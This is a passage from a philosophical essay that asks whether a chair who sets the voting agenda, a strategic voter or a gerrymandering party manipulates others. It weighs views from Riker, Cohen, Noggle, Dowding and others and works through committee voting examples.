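On a trickery account, it depends on what members 4 and 5 believed. They may have voted no because they wrongly thought large would beat small, or they may have had no idea and wanted to keep their favourite in play. Either way, the chair told them nothing. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) cites James Mahon's distinction between deceiving people and keeping them in ignorance. It also cites Thomas Carson's view that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it. By this standard, a chair who happens to know how everyone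 ranks the aircraft can keep quiet without deceiving anyone, but the silence may be deceptive if it is the chair's job to explain where each vote will lead.

Renzo's account has a different difficulty. *The Ethics of Manipulation* points out that philosophers use several notions of a reason, and that accounts like this one are hard to judge until it is clear which notion they use. Members 4 and 5 had a good reason to vote no given what they knew, but a better reason to vote yes given the actual rankings. If their reasons depend on the actual rankings, the chair deliberately got them to do something they had most reason not to do, which is close to Renzo's definition of manipulation.

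Gorin's full definition, which Cohen quotes, probably does include this chair. Under it, someone who deliberately influences another person without coercion manipulates them if any one of four conditions is met. The first is that the influencer believes the other person lacks sufficient reason to do what the influencer wants. A chair who knows all the rankings knows that a no vote will deprive members 4 and 5 of the medium aircraft and get them nothing in return. Another condition covers an influencer who thinks the other person has good reason to act, but who is acting for some other purpose. That seems too broad, since it would apply to a car dealer who sells you exactly the car you need but only cares about the commission. Cohen makes the same objection with an example in which David truthfully tells Dina that she would make useful contacts at a party, hoping that she will bring a friend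 he likes. Cohen thinks this isn't manipulation if Dina asked for his advice, although it may be if David brought up the party himself.

Oregon's school boards are a problem for the pressure account. A voter whose ideal budget is 50, and who approves 79 because the fallback is 20, is giving in to what looks a lot like pressure. But the voter isn't acting against their better judgement, because 79 is slightly better for them than 20, so on Noggle's 2025 account this isn't manipulation. Someone who thinks any non-coercive pressure is enough for manipulation could disagree, but they would have to explain how the board applies the pressure when the law sets the fallback.

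Agenda setting may therefore sometimes affect people's reasoning. The argument for a narrow definition is strongest when the chair's plan would work even if voters foresaw every step, and weaker when the plan depends on their not foreseeing it. The argument may also be weaker when someone chooses which issues to raise, since Noggle's 1996 paper includes a standard for what people pay attention to.

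### What ordinary speech includes

The narrow view conflicts with ordinary usage, because people do call gerrymandering and rigged agendas manipulation. Rudinow was sure that Smith had manipulated the admitting officer, whom he hadn't deceived. Cohen objects that Noggle's 1996 account leaves out cases where someone changes the victim's circumstances, a restriction he calls "at odds with common usage". He adds that there is no sharp line between influencing a person and influencing their surroundings. Much of the recent debate is about nudges, such as putting salad at eye level in a cafeteria, which work by changing people's surroundings.

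Defenders of the narrow view can reply that "manipulate" has two senses, which Cohen himself separates. In the first, which comes from the Latin for "hand", a doctor manipulates a fracture or a worker manipulates machinery. In the second, one person manipulates another. People who say that a party manipulated the electoral map or that a chair manipulated the agenda may be using the first sense, since maps and agendas are things. This is a good reply for gerrymandering but not for Smith's case, because Rudinow said that Smith manipulated the officer, not the hospital's rules.

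Noggle offers another explanation, which starts by comparing psychological manipulation to a trick and situational manipulation to a trap. A trap works by closing off options, but people usually disguise their traps because they work best unnoticed. We may call gerrymandering manipulation because of the pretence that usually comes with it, and then mistakenly apply the word to the redrawing of the boundaries as well. One could test this by describing the same gerrymander to two groups of people, with the secrecy for one group and without it for the other, and asking each group whether the gerrymander is manipulation. If most people in both groups said yes, Noggle's explanation would look weak.

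Barnhill seems to offer a compromise by recognising a kind of manipulation in which someone changes a person's options or situation "and thereby changes her attitudes". In her example, you and your partner are discussing a family camping trip that you don't want to take. Your partner calls out to the children to ask who wants to go, and they cheer. You decide, correctly, that going is now better than disappointing them. Cohen uses this case against Noggle's 2025 account, because you know exactly what your partner is doing and giving in isn't a mistake. The objection seems right, since most people would call this manipulation and a definition that requires a mistake can't explain why.

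Your partner changed the situation in order to change your mind, and succeeded. Barnhill's wider category therefore covers Smith's admitting officer and the wrecking amendment. It could also cover the flying club, if we count members 4 and 5's changed votes as changed attitudes. But it doesn't cover a chair who sets the order of votes among three sincere voters, because their attitudes stay the same. Her formal definition is narrower still, because it refers to "directly influencing" someone's beliefs, desires or emotions.

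Another of Cohen's examples resembles a chair leading a committee through a series of votes. Daphne wants Gabby to choose D over A, and Gabby doesn't mind which she gets. Daphne first gives Gabby good reasons to choose B, waits until Gabby is used to it, then persuades her to move to C and finally to D. Gabby makes no mistake at any step and is happy with D, but Cohen thinks Daphne has manipulated her. However, Daphne changes Gabby's mind at every step, whereas the committee members rank the options the same way throughout. The example is therefore good evidence that people can manipulate someone without causing a mistake, but not that they can do it without changing what anyone thinks.

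### Manipulation without a sharp boundary

Cohen's own answer is to stop looking for a definition. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which means that there is a set of criteria and no single one is necessary. The more of them a case meets, the closer it is to a typical example. He lists ten. The right-hand column shows how they might apply to a chair who orders the votes of the three-voter committee to get A:

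| Cohen's criterion | Does the chair meet it? |
|---|---|
| Kind of intention | Probably. The chair treats the members' votes as predictable steps towards A. |
| Intensity of intention | Yes. The chair has planned the whole sequence. |
| Getting into the target's head | Partly. The chair has to know the members' rankings but doesn't change them. |
| Exploiting a psychological vulnerability | No |
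| Bypassing or subverting rational control | No |
| Lack of transparency | Not necessarily. The plan can work in the open. |
| Effect on the target | Bad for voters 2 and 3, who both prefer C to A |
| Acting for the influencer's own sake | Yes, if the chair personally wants A |
| Making the target a pawn in a larger plan | Yes |
| Low expectation of being influenced | Yes, if the members think of the chair as neutral |

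The chair clearly meets around half of the criteria and partly meets a few others. It clearly fails two, which are essential according to accounts based on reasoning. That makes the chair a borderline case and explains why people who agree about all the facts still disagree about whether the word "manipulation" applies.

However, counting criteria can't settle the matter. Cohen thinks we perceive manipulation more than we infer it, by seeing one person operate another like a machine. Some people will see the chair this way, because the chair uses each member's vote like a machine part, while others will see someone asking honest questions and getting honest answers. If both are looking at the same facts, it is hard to know what either could say to convince the other. Someone who favours the narrow view could even accept Cohen's account and say that the chair is far from a typical case of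 manipulation.

Cohen's account also makes manipulation a less serious charge. *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports his view that manipulation isn't even typically bad, and Cohen (2025) argues in *On Manipulation in Politics* that some political manipulation is not wrong. If he is right, we could call the chair a manipulator without knowing whether the chair did anything wrong.

### What else could be wrong with it

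Those who say that the chair didn't manipulate anyone need another explanation of what might be wrong. One, which Noggle tentatively suggests, is that it is a power grab. Setting an agenda and drawing electoral boundaries are supposed to be administrative jobs, so someone who uses them to win gains power that the jobs weren't meant to provide. This explains why being open about the plan isn't enough, since announcing that you will misuse your position doesn't give you permission to do it.

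It also implies different answers for different positions. A club that asks a member to run a meeting probably expects that member to keep their own preferences out of it. A school board has the job of proposing a budget, so asking for a large one is not in itself a misuse of its role. James McClurg had no special position to misuse when he proposed that the president serve for life, because any delegate could make a motion. These answers seem sensible, but they depend on knowing what a position is for, which a small club's written rules may not specify.

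In a 2023 paper that *The Ethics of Manipulation* discusses, Sophie Gibert makes the more general proposal that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation. When it is wrong, she argues, that is because it infringes some other right. She also thinks that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. If so, we should ask whether the chair infringed a right that the members had, and it hardly matters whether the chair's act counts as manipulation.

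It is difficult to identify that right. *The Ethics of Manipulation* points out that Gibert needs rights that we have independent reasons to believe in, or her view will look ad hoc. If the club's rules tell the chair to be impartial, the members have an obvious complaint. If the rules let the chair choose any order, we can say that the members have a right to a fair agenda, but then we need to explain what makes an agenda fair, which is the question we started with. *Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to Gibert, also objects that her examples of acceptable manipulation come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where people already disagree about which tactics are acceptable. The same is true of committee politics. Some people see it as a contest in which any legal move is fair, so their feeling that the chair did nothing wrong may not be good evidence.

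Political scientists have long studied the chair's kind of influence as a form of power, whether or not they call it "manipulation". In 1962, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people have power when they win open disputes and also when they keep issues that threaten them from coming up for decision. The school board has this second kind of power, because voters who would rather spend 50 than 79 never get to vote for 50. Steven Lukes later added a third kind, shaping what people want so that they never complain. That is much closer to psychological manipulation, and the chair of the three-voter committee doesn't do it.

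Bachrach and Baratz's idea explains what the chair controls, but not why controlling it is wrong. Every agenda leaves something out, however well-meaning the chair is, so the idea needs a further principle about who should decide what gets left out.

Political equality gives people a reason to object to agenda setting even if it isn't manipulation. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens should have an equal say in the decisions that bind them all. Niko Kolodny argues that they should have an equal opportunity to influence those decisions, because otherwise some people stand above others. Suppose that voter 1 is also the chair. Each member has one vote, but voter 1 can guarantee that A wins, while the other two can only vote on the questions they are given. The other two could complain about this even if voter 1 had never deceived anyone, had broken no rule and sincerely believed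 that A was best for everybody. Their complaint would be the same if the club had openly given voter 1 two extra votes, which nobody would call manipulation.

I think this is the best of the four explanations for the three-voter case, because it identifies something the other members lack without assuming that there was a correct result.

It also suggests a remedy, which is to draw lots for the order of the committee's votes. Each option would then have a one-in-three chance of winning, and voter 1 would have no more influence than anyone else. Two of the three members would still prefer another option to the winner, but they could no longer blame the chair for the result.

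## Riker's view that no agenda is neutral, so setting one to win is no wrong

Riker saw no need to stop a chair from deciding the result, as drawing lots would do in the three-voter committee. In *The Art of Political Manipulation*, he defends the chairman of a flying club who arranged the votes to get the aircraft he wanted. In passages that Noggle quotes, Riker says that the chairman "could not have constructed an outcome-neutral agenda" and asks, "Is it not an odd standard to require a man to act against himself?"

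### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the defence looks something like this:

1. Different fair procedures can give different results from the same preferences.
2. If no option beats all the others, the group has no single preference that the chair could betray.
3. The group can't decide without an agenda, and every agenda favours some result.
4. Nobody should have to act against their own interests, so a chair who has to pick an agenda may pick the one that suits them.
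5. A chair who picks a favourable agenda therefore wrongs nobody.

The first premise is easy to confirm. Suppose nine people rank three options:

- Four voters: A, then B, then C
- Three voters: C, then B, then A
- Two voters: B, then C, then A

If the option with the most first-choice votes wins, the group gets A. If the top two go to a runoff, C beats A by five votes to four. If the group compares the options two at a time, B beats A by five to four and C by six to three, so B is the Condorcet winner. Kurrild-Klitgaard's *Empirical social choice* (2014) describes a real example Riker used, in which scientists ranked possible spacecraft trajectories. Two of the four voting methods applied to their rankings picked one set of trajectories, and the other two picked a different set. Plurality voting would have picked a third set. Riker concluded that even Zeus, knowing every voter's true tastes,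 couldn't predict a group's choice without also knowing its voting method.

The nine voters do have a Condorcet winner, though, so the second premise doesn't apply to them. Someone who chose plurality voting to make A win would be defeating a majority that prefers B. Riker could answer that the Condorcet winner is only what one method picks, and that nobody has shown that method to be the right one. This argument, from his earlier book *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), goes well beyond the claim about cycles.

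### What Riker thought votes could mean

In that book, Riker argued against populism, by which he meant the idea that voting reveals the will of the people and that governments ought to carry out that will. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended*, distinguishes a strong version of this idea from a weak one.

On the strong version, there is a correct way to turn people's preferences into a group preference. Riker answered with a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. Arrow set four conditions. The method must work whatever the individual rankings are. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no one person's preferences may always decide the group's ranking. Arrow proved that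 no method meets all four conditions, so every method short of dictatorship violates at least one of the other three, and people can reasonably disagree about which to give up.

Under the weak version, this is true, but we can still treat the result of any method a group has agreed on as the group's will. Riker argued against this using a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that if a voting rule picks a single winner, allows at least three possible winners and isn't a dictatorship, somebody will in some situation do better by misreporting their preferences. Riker argued that we can't tell from a result whether anyone misreported their preferences or arranged the agenda, so we can't read the result as the people's will. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham, 2013) quotes a passage saying that populism fails "merely because it is empty".

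Riker still thought elections worthwhile, because they let people remove officials who govern badly. He also emphasized constitutional limits, which he called "the main defense against populist excesses" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2013).

The argument about meaning has a gap, however. Even if some results may be manipulated, it doesn't follow that we can never trust any of them. Dowding credits this objection to Gerry Mackie, a political theorist who wrote a long reply to Riker, and Bet On It's *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* similarly objects that Riker treats hypothetical possibilities as facts. Mackie also pointed out that a successful agenda setter needs a good idea of what people prefer, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that votes can't reveal it. A chair who knows everyone's rankings knows whether there is a Condorcet winner, so a chair who engineers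 that option's defeat can't claim that the group's wishes were unknown.

Even if Riker was right about populism, the chair may still wrong the other members of the three-voter committee. Suppose a referee is about to toss a coin to decide which of two football teams gets the kick-off. Neither team deserves it more, and there is no right answer about which should get it. If the referee instead gives it to the team his daughter plays for, the other team can fairly complain about how he treated them. Their complaint doesn't depend on the two teams having a collective will that he ignored. Similarly, the other committee members can complain that the chair had more influence than they did.

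Riker's own account of democracy also depends on people knowing whom to remove, and they may not be able to learn this from the votes alone. Andrew Sabl, whose work Noggle discusses, thinks the problem is worse in real politics, because politicians can overwhelm the public with procedural detail and it often isn't rational for outsiders to learn enough to follow it. Sabl accepts that heresthetic may be harmless in the abstract. But if outsiders can't follow it, the threat of losing office does little to restrain the people who use it.

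### Dowding and van Hees on strategic voting

Like Riker, Dowding and van Hees defend manipulation. Their *In Praise of Manipulation* (2006, published in a journal in 2008) is probably the most thorough defence of it. They distinguish two kinds, strategic voting and agenda setting, and concentrate on the first.

One objection to strategic voting is that it is insincere. Dowding and van Hees reply with the example of people who preferred Ralph Nader in the 2000 American presidential election but voted for Al Gore, because Nader couldn't win and they wanted to keep George W. Bush out. Given the realistic alternatives, these voters wanted Gore to win and voted for him for that reason. Dowding and van Hees compare them to someone who would like champagne but buys beer because it is all they can afford.

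They do think that some strategic voting is insincere, and they give an example with four voters. The status quo, X, stays in place unless one option has more first-choice votes than any other. One voter puts Y first, one puts X first and two put Z first, so Z wins. The voter who prefers X ranks Z last. If that voter claims to like Y best, without wanting Y to win, Y and Z tie with two votes each and X stays in place.

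Dowding and van Hees prove that a voting rule rules out the need for this second kind of manipulation exactly when it meets a condition they call top-monotonicity. Under a top-monotonic rule, a winning option must still win if some voters change their rankings to put it first, however they reorder the other options. Plurality voting meets this condition, but the four-voter rule doesn't, because X won when one voter replaced X with Y as first choice and lost when that voter moved X back to the top.

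The other objection is that strategic voting makes decisions opaque. Satterthwaite had argued that it favours skilled voters, wastes effort, encourages people to hide their preferences, makes politicians' voting records hard to interpret and leaves results partly to chance. Dowding and van Hees think the problem in most of these cases is that some people know more than others. They also see a benefit for democracy, because people who vote strategically have to understand the voting rule, think about their second and third choices, and find out what other people want. They accept that the disadvantages may sometimes be very serious.

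Some of this applies to a chair. A chair who puts B against C before bringing in A misreports nobody's preferences, so a chair can set a favourable agenda without being insincere. A chair's power may also encourage members to learn about the procedure, and that knowledge can sometimes protect them, as an example in Dowding shows.

Five people from a business school and four from a theology school are choosing one drink for a reception. They use the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, with none for last place. The business school likes beer best and coffee next. The theologians like coffee best and don't drink alcohol. The organiser wants alcohol, and so adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to a list of six drinks. The business school ranks all four above coffee, while the theologians rank them below beer:

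| List and votes | Coffee | Beer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six drinks, sincere votes | 40 | 25 | Coffee |
| Ten drinks, sincere votes | 56 | 61 | Beer |
| Ten drinks, theologians put beer last | 56 | 45 | Coffee |

The theologians can defeat the organiser if they realise what is happening and agree on a response. But if the business school's five members respond by moving coffee to the bottom of their ballots, coffee falls to 36 points and water, neither school's favourite, wins with 52.

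Dowding and van Hees's defence of strategic voting as fair doesn't extend to a chair who sets the agenda, so someone can accept all they say about voters and still object to the chair. Critics say that Nader's supporters had an unfair advantage because they could fall back on a second candidate. Dowding and van Hees reply that each supporter had one vote, like everyone else, and could use it as they liked. But a chair who is also a member has both a vote and control of the agenda. This inequality can remain when everyone has the same information, since the chair of the three-voter committee can pick the winner even if the voters look ahead.

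### From "unavoidable" to "permissible"

Riker's third premise is that the chair can't avoid favouring some result. People defend nudges in the same way. A surgeon has to describe an operation's results somehow, and patients may respond differently to a 90 per cent survival rate than to a 10 per cent death rate. So it can seem harmless to choose whichever description leads to the better decision.

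*The Ethics of Manipulation* answers with the story of Jones, who is riding a packed subway car to a job interview and can't help bumping into people. A rival for the job is in the same car, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, to make him late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that obviously doesn't excuse what Jones did.

The story shows that an unavoidable kind of influence isn't automatically acceptable when someone uses it on purpose. But if Jones had kept still, his rival would have reached the interview and nobody else would have lost anything, whereas in the committee's case, if the chair doesn't bring about A, the result will be B or C and a different pair of members will be unhappy.

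A closer comparison is a car so full that the doors can't close until one passenger gets off. The passengers let Jones, who is standing at the door, choose who it will be, and he chooses his rival. Somebody had to lose a place this time, yet Jones still seems to have done something wrong, because he used a task the passengers had left to him to get ahead in an unrelated competition. But the complaint is weaker than in the original story, because the rival had no better claim to stay than anyone else.

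Noggle raises a different objection. Riker also applied his argument to gerrymandering, on the grounds that there is no uniquely correct way to draw electoral districts. Noggle accepts this but denies that all maps are therefore equally legitimate. Suppose 60 people support party X and 40 support party Y, and they have to be divided into five districts of 20:

| Map | X and Y supporters in each district | Seats for X | Seats for Y |
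|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 20–0, 20–0, 20–0, 0–20, 0–20 | 3 | 2 |
| Even | 12–8 in all five | 5 | 0 |
| Packed | 9–11, 9–11, 9–11, 17–3, 16–4 | 2 | 3 |

People could argue about which of the first two maps is better, since the separate map matches seats to votes and the even map makes every district one that either party might one day win. The packed map is much harder to defend because it gives most of the seats to the party with 40 per cent of the votes. We can see that it is worse than the separate map without knowing which map is best.

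Some agendas are open to the same criticism. The four-option agenda that led a group to D, when all three voters preferred A, is bad by any reasonable standard. But the objection has little force in the original three-voter case. A, B and C are each one member's first choice, another's second and another's last, so nothing in the rankings makes one result worse than the others. If the chair does wrong there, it must be because of how or why the chair chose the order. Riker's argument can't establish how often real groups are this evenly balanced, which is a factual question.

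### Lots and rules made in advance

The third premise also treats a true claim and a false one as one claim. The committee does need an order of votes, and each order has its own winner, but the chair does not have to choose the order by looking at who will win. The chair could draw lots, which is a neutral way to choose an agenda even if no agenda is neutral.

This also answers Riker's question about acting against oneself. A chair who wants A and draws lots isn't working for B or C. Similarly, a judge whose brother is on trial can be fair by letting another judge take the case, without having to convict him. The chair gives up an advantage by drawing lots, and Riker might say this is still too much to ask, but it would only put the chair on the same footing as the other members.

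Drawing lots works less well when the group votes on one option at a time. In the invented flying club of five, the chair could begin by asking about the small, medium or large aircraft. Medium wins if the first question is about small or large, and small wins if it is about medium. Drawing lots for the first question would give medium a two-in-three chance of winning, small a one-in-three chance and large no chance. That may be reasonable, because medium is the Condorcet winner, but someone still had to decide which agendas to include in the draw.

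A group could instead draw one ballot at random and adopt that person's favourite. Dowding points out that this is the one kind of voting system that nobody can manipulate. An agenda setter has no order of votes to arrange, and voters have no reason to name anything except their favourite. But in the flying club, medium would have only a one-in-five chance of winning, although it would beat either alternative in a two-way vote.

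Another solution is to fix the order by a rule made in advance, as parliaments do when they keep the status quo for the final vote. This favours the status quo, but people who wrote the rule years ago couldn't have known which options would come up or who would support them, so they couldn't have aimed it at this result. This solution fails if someone proposes the rule a week before a vote they can already foresee, or if the setter can still add options. As Nurmi notes, a new option can sometimes create a cycle that includes the old Condorcet winner, and then the order matters again.

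Groups sometimes want a partisan agenda setter, as when a legislature lets the majority party choose a leader who everyone knows will schedule votes to suit the party. Riker's conclusion is more convincing there, but mainly because the group decided to give the leader that power. The lack of a neutral agenda adds very little support.

Riker's third premise is hardest to escape when someone has to decide what a group will discuss. In a 1993 book quoted in *An Intellectual Odyssey*, he described all the things people might talk about as a "misty swamp", from which politicians form the much smaller set of issues that the group considers. Three library sites can be drawn from a hat, but nobody can list every issue that might matter and draw from that. Letting each member put one issue on the agenda would at least give them equal influence, but it wouldn't help the housing co-operative member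 with asthma if it never occurred to them that a new heating system might affect the air.

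## The view that a concealed purpose makes it manipulation

A chair who doesn't want to give up the choice of agenda by drawing lots could at least tell the members what the agenda is for. Several political theorists think that whether the chair is a manipulator depends on this openness. They focus less on the voters' thinking than on what the chair is hiding. On their view, two chairs could put the same options in the same order and get the same result, but only the one who concealed the agenda's purpose would be manipulating anybody.

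### Hidden influence and hidden intentions

Robert Goodin gave an early and influential version of the idea in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980). He defined manipulation as power exercised "deceptively" and "against the putative will of its objects". Noggle explains a person's putative will as the choice they would have made without the manipulation. An act can meet both conditions without being seriously wrong. According to City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, the book's value lies in its catalogue of political tactics, only a few of which Goodin found "ethically worrisome".

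The chair of the three-voter committee is hard to classify as a manipulator under either test. Each member takes the same side on any given pair of options whatever the order, so if a putative will is about how to vote, the chair goes against nobody's. If it is about which option should win, every possible result goes against the will of two members, so even a chair who drew lots would count as a manipulator. Under the deception test, a silent chair has told no lies, and silence deceives people only if they were entitled to an explanation.

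Other writers base manipulation on concealment without requiring deception. Alan Ware's 1981 account requires that the target doesn't know or doesn't understand how the manipulator is affecting their choice. Alan Strudler, whom *The Ethics of Manipulation* quotes, thinks it is enough that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". This fits the chair of the invented flying club, who relied on members 4 and 5 not looking ahead, but not the chair of the three-voter committee, whose plan can work without being hidden.

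Manipulation that nobody hides is hard to explain on these accounts. Noggle's political example is the "Daisy" advertisement of 1964, which showed a small child counting petals just before a nuclear explosion and implied that Barry Goldwater would start a nuclear war. People often cite it as a textbook case of manipulation, but viewers could hardly miss that its makers wanted to frighten them out of voting for Goldwater.

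In *On the concept of political manipulation*, Whitfield (2022) focuses on hidden intentions rather than hidden influence. On his definition, a manipulator tries to get another agent to want, prefer, intend or do something other than what the manipulator takes that agent's will to be, using methods that "obscure and render deniable" the manipulator's intentions. His examples include callers who falsely tell minority voters that polling places have closed, a voter who submits an inaccurate ranking to get a better result, and a committee that draws an electoral map to isolate the opposition's support. He thinks people can disagree about which of these acts are wrong and still agree that they are the same kind of act.

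Whitfield wants an account that also covers the manipulation of committees, institutions and states, so the "other agent" doesn't have to be a person. A chair could then manipulate a committee by getting it to choose something other than what the chair believes the committee's will to be, and a government could do the same to another state by hiding why it wants a treaty. This would make it easier to count the chair's case as manipulation, because no single member would have to choose differently. But the chair would have to believe that the committee had a will of its own, and in a majority cycle it is hard to say what that would be.

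A chair can easily deny having a hidden purpose in setting an agenda. Every committee has to vote in some order, so a chair who puts B against C first can always say that it was the obvious way to start, and no one can disprove this from the votes alone. Whitfield sometimes says that manipulation requires only plausible deniability. Noggle replies that this leaves open how plausible the denial must be, and to whom. A chair's excuse might convince a new member of the committee but not a long-serving one.

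### Suitable reasons and testimonial honesty

Dowding and Oprea, in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, set two conditions that influence must meet to avoid being manipulative.

The first condition, suitable reasons, requires you to think that the reasons you offer someone for believing or doing something really do support it. They don't have to be decisive for you. For example, a recovering alcoholic can recommend a local brewery's beer over a big manufacturer's on moral grounds, although he won't drink either. The second condition, testimonial honesty, requires you to intend to give people true and relevant information, and not to hide information that bears on your own intentions. You can meet this condition even if you are mistaken or don't tell people everything.

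An influence needs to meet both conditions, and it can meet one without the other. In an example that Dowding and Oprea take from Gorin, a man tries to get someone to commit suicide by persuading him that there is no God. The man believes his own arguments, so the information is honest, but he doesn't think any of it is a reason for suicide. A company that sells junk food as nutritious fails the other condition. Nutritional value would be a suitable reason to buy the food, but the company knows the food has none.

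This approach is attractive partly because it doesn't require judging how well the target reasoned, a task that caused so much trouble for the accounts based on a person's thinking. It also applies to people who influence others by arranging their situation without giving reasons. Dowding and Oprea think that such people automatically fail the honesty condition, so their influence is always at least slightly manipulative. On this view, a cafeteria that puts salad at eye level manipulates its customers a little, and stops doing so if it puts up a sign explaining why. Singapore writes to citizens and permanent residents to tell them that it presumes they consent to donate their organs unless they opt out.

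Dowding and Oprea also list a party that redraws districts and a chair who times a vote to suit herself. They clearly don't want to treat these people and the cafeteria as equally manipulative, so they need a way to measure how manipulative a hidden arrangement is. They propose a hypothetical disclosure test, in which we imagine the person explaining themselves honestly and consider how embarrassed they would be and how the people affected would react.

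### An honest announcement

Suppose a council of nine has to decide whether to sell a playing field. The chair and three others want to sell, and the other five don't. The chair moves the vote from tonight to the 24th, when two of her opponents will be abroad, and says only that tonight's agenda is rather full. On the 24th the sale passes by four votes to three.

An honest announcement would have gone something like this:

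> I am moving the vote on selling the playing field to the 24th. If we voted tonight, the sale would lose by five votes to four. On the 24th two of its opponents will be away, and it will pass by four votes to three. We have time to vote tonight, but I want the sale to go through.

The chair failed the honesty condition because the reason she gave wasn't her real one. She would have failed it even if she had moved the vote without giving any reason. The test is more useful for judging how bad this is. Most chairs would be mortified to read the announcement out, partly because they would never accept its reason from anyone else. This chair would have been furious if an opponent had moved the vote to a day when two of her own supporters were away. Her five opponents would also feel manipulated if they heard the announcement, so the case is severe on both counts.

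Another chair might make the same change, just as silently, because a valuation of the field will arrive on the 20th. She could honestly tell the council, without embarrassment, that it ought to know what the field is worth before selling it, and most of her opponents would probably accept that reason. By Dowding and Oprea's standard, she would still have manipulated the council by not explaining herself, but only mildly. Both chairs changed the agenda in exactly the same way, and the vote might go the same way for both, so it would be difficult to tell them apart using an account based only on the voters' thinking.

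This measure is rough, though, because embarrassment depends on the chair's character and on local custom. In a legislature where party leaders routinely wait for a good day, a leader might make the announcement without embarrassment. Dowding and Oprea mention a similar complaint about Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's rule that governments should adopt only policies they would be willing to defend in public. Some governments seem quite comfortable defending very manipulative policies.

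The reactions of the people affected help correct for a chair who feels no shame, but members of a group will react in different ways. The chair's three allies on the council would probably not feel manipulated. Some opponents would resent even the delay for the valuation, just because they were going to win tonight.

It is also unclear whose embarrassment counts when several people set an agenda together. Noggle raises this problem for accounts that depend on what the manipulator thinks of the reasons offered. Dozens of people may work on one campaign advertisement, and the attitude that matters could be everyone's, the majority's, or that of whoever made the final decision. Software that orders the options may have no purpose to disclose.

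### The party that admits it

Suppose the chair actually reads out her announcement. She has told the truth and hidden nothing, so she meets the honesty condition. The other condition is harder to apply, because she is telling her opponents what will happen, not offering them a reason to agree with her. But she sincerely acts on the reason she gives for the date, which is that the sale will pass. On a literal reading, then, she meets both conditions and isn't manipulating anyone.

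Noggle finds this kind of result hard to believe, and gives gerrymandering as an example. A party that packs its opponents into a few districts gains the same seats whether it pretends to be tidying up the boundaries or admits that it wants to win. He thinks people call this manipulation because it is a power grab, and admitting the motive doesn't change that. He accepts that parties usually have good reason to hide what they are doing, but so do car thieves, and nobody thinks that hiding a car theft makes it manipulation.

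Open gerrymanders also happen outside philosophers' examples. Compact's *Gerrymandering Is Democratic* describes how parties in a few American states redrew their districts mid-decade, apparently to protect their hold on power before the 2026 elections. States usually redistrict after the census, so the timing made the purpose hard to miss.

Defenders of the concealment view could accept that an open gerrymander isn't manipulation. It might be just as wrong for another reason, such as being an abuse of office. We already make a similar distinction between kinds of theft. A pickpocket and a mugger may take the same wallet, but we use different words for them because only the pickpocket works by stealth.

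Defenders of this view could also treat concealment as a matter of degree. On Cohen's cluster account, for example, an open gerrymander would be a less typical case of manipulation than a secret one, but could still count. Most people would probably agree, but defenders would have to give up the claim that the hidden purpose makes something manipulation.

A third possibility is to strengthen the suitable reasons condition by requiring people to rely on reasons they would accept from anybody. The party would reject "it wins us more seats" as a justification for its opponents' map, so its open gerrymander would count as manipulation. So would the council chair's delay after her frank announcement. But the fault would then be the party's double standard rather than concealment.

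Perhaps the best reply is that the importance of concealment depends on what people could do if they knew the purpose. If the council chair announces hers in time, the two travellers can change their flights, or the five opponents can insist on voting tonight. By hiding it, she takes away those options. Voters in a packed district can complain, campaign or go to court, but they can't undo the map by voting differently, so secrecy deprives them of less. This explains why Noggle's example is so persuasive, even though it doesn't show that concealment never matters.

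### When the voters look ahead

The members of the three-voter committee can respond by voting strategically. For example, voter 1 can back B against A to keep C from winning. The first vote is then in effect a choice between B and C, because A would lose to C in the second vote.

Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, uses this cycle to introduce what political scientists call sophisticated voting. The same reasoning gives a result for each of the other orders:

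| First vote | Last option to enter | Winner if all vote sincerely | Winner if all look ahead | Who votes against their own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B | Voter 1, for B |
| B against C | A | A | C | Voter 2, for C |
| A against C | B | B | A | Voter 3, for A |

When the voters look ahead, the winner is whichever option beats the last one to enter. Under each order, one member then gets their second choice instead of their last. But each option still wins under one of the orders, so a setter who expects the voters to look ahead only has to pick a different order.

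Disclosure can hurt or help the chair, depending on whether the chair expects it. Suppose the chair wants A and has fixed the order that works with sincere voters, in which A enters only in the final vote. If the chair then has to read out the rankings and explain the plan, voter 2 can switch to C in the first vote, and A loses. But a chair who knows from the start that this announcement is coming will choose the third order. There, A wins only if voter 3 understands that C would lose to B in the final vote, so this chair wants the members to be well informed.

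The chair does have to guess correctly how the members will vote. Suppose the chair is voter 1. If A comes in last and the others look ahead, the result is C, voter 1's last choice. If B comes in last and the others vote sincerely, the result is B, voter 1's second choice. If B is worth half as much as A to voter 1, and C is worth nothing, voter 1 does better by bringing B in last whenever the chance that the others look ahead is more than one in three.

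Openness helps the invented flying club far more. Once members 4 and 5 know the rankings, they can vote for the medium aircraft at the first opportunity, and no other order would help the chair. *No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) cites a classical result that an agenda setter can't change the outcome if and only if one option beats all the others. The club has such an option, so its chair depends on the members not knowing the rankings. The three-voter committee has no such option, and its chair needs only to know how much the members understand.

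### What committees learn

In experiments, people often fail to look ahead, at least at first. Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, tested almost the same committee as the three-voter one. With two of their options renamed to match, each group of nine had three people with each of the three rankings, and voted on A against B, then on the winner against C. Sincere voting would produce C. If the three people in voter 1's position looked ahead and voted for B, the group would choose B.

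Eckel and Holt ran eight sessions, and each group met ten times. In some sessions everyone knew how many people held each ranking, while in others they knew only their own ranking. Some groups got new rankings at every meeting, and others kept the same ones until they reached the strategic result.

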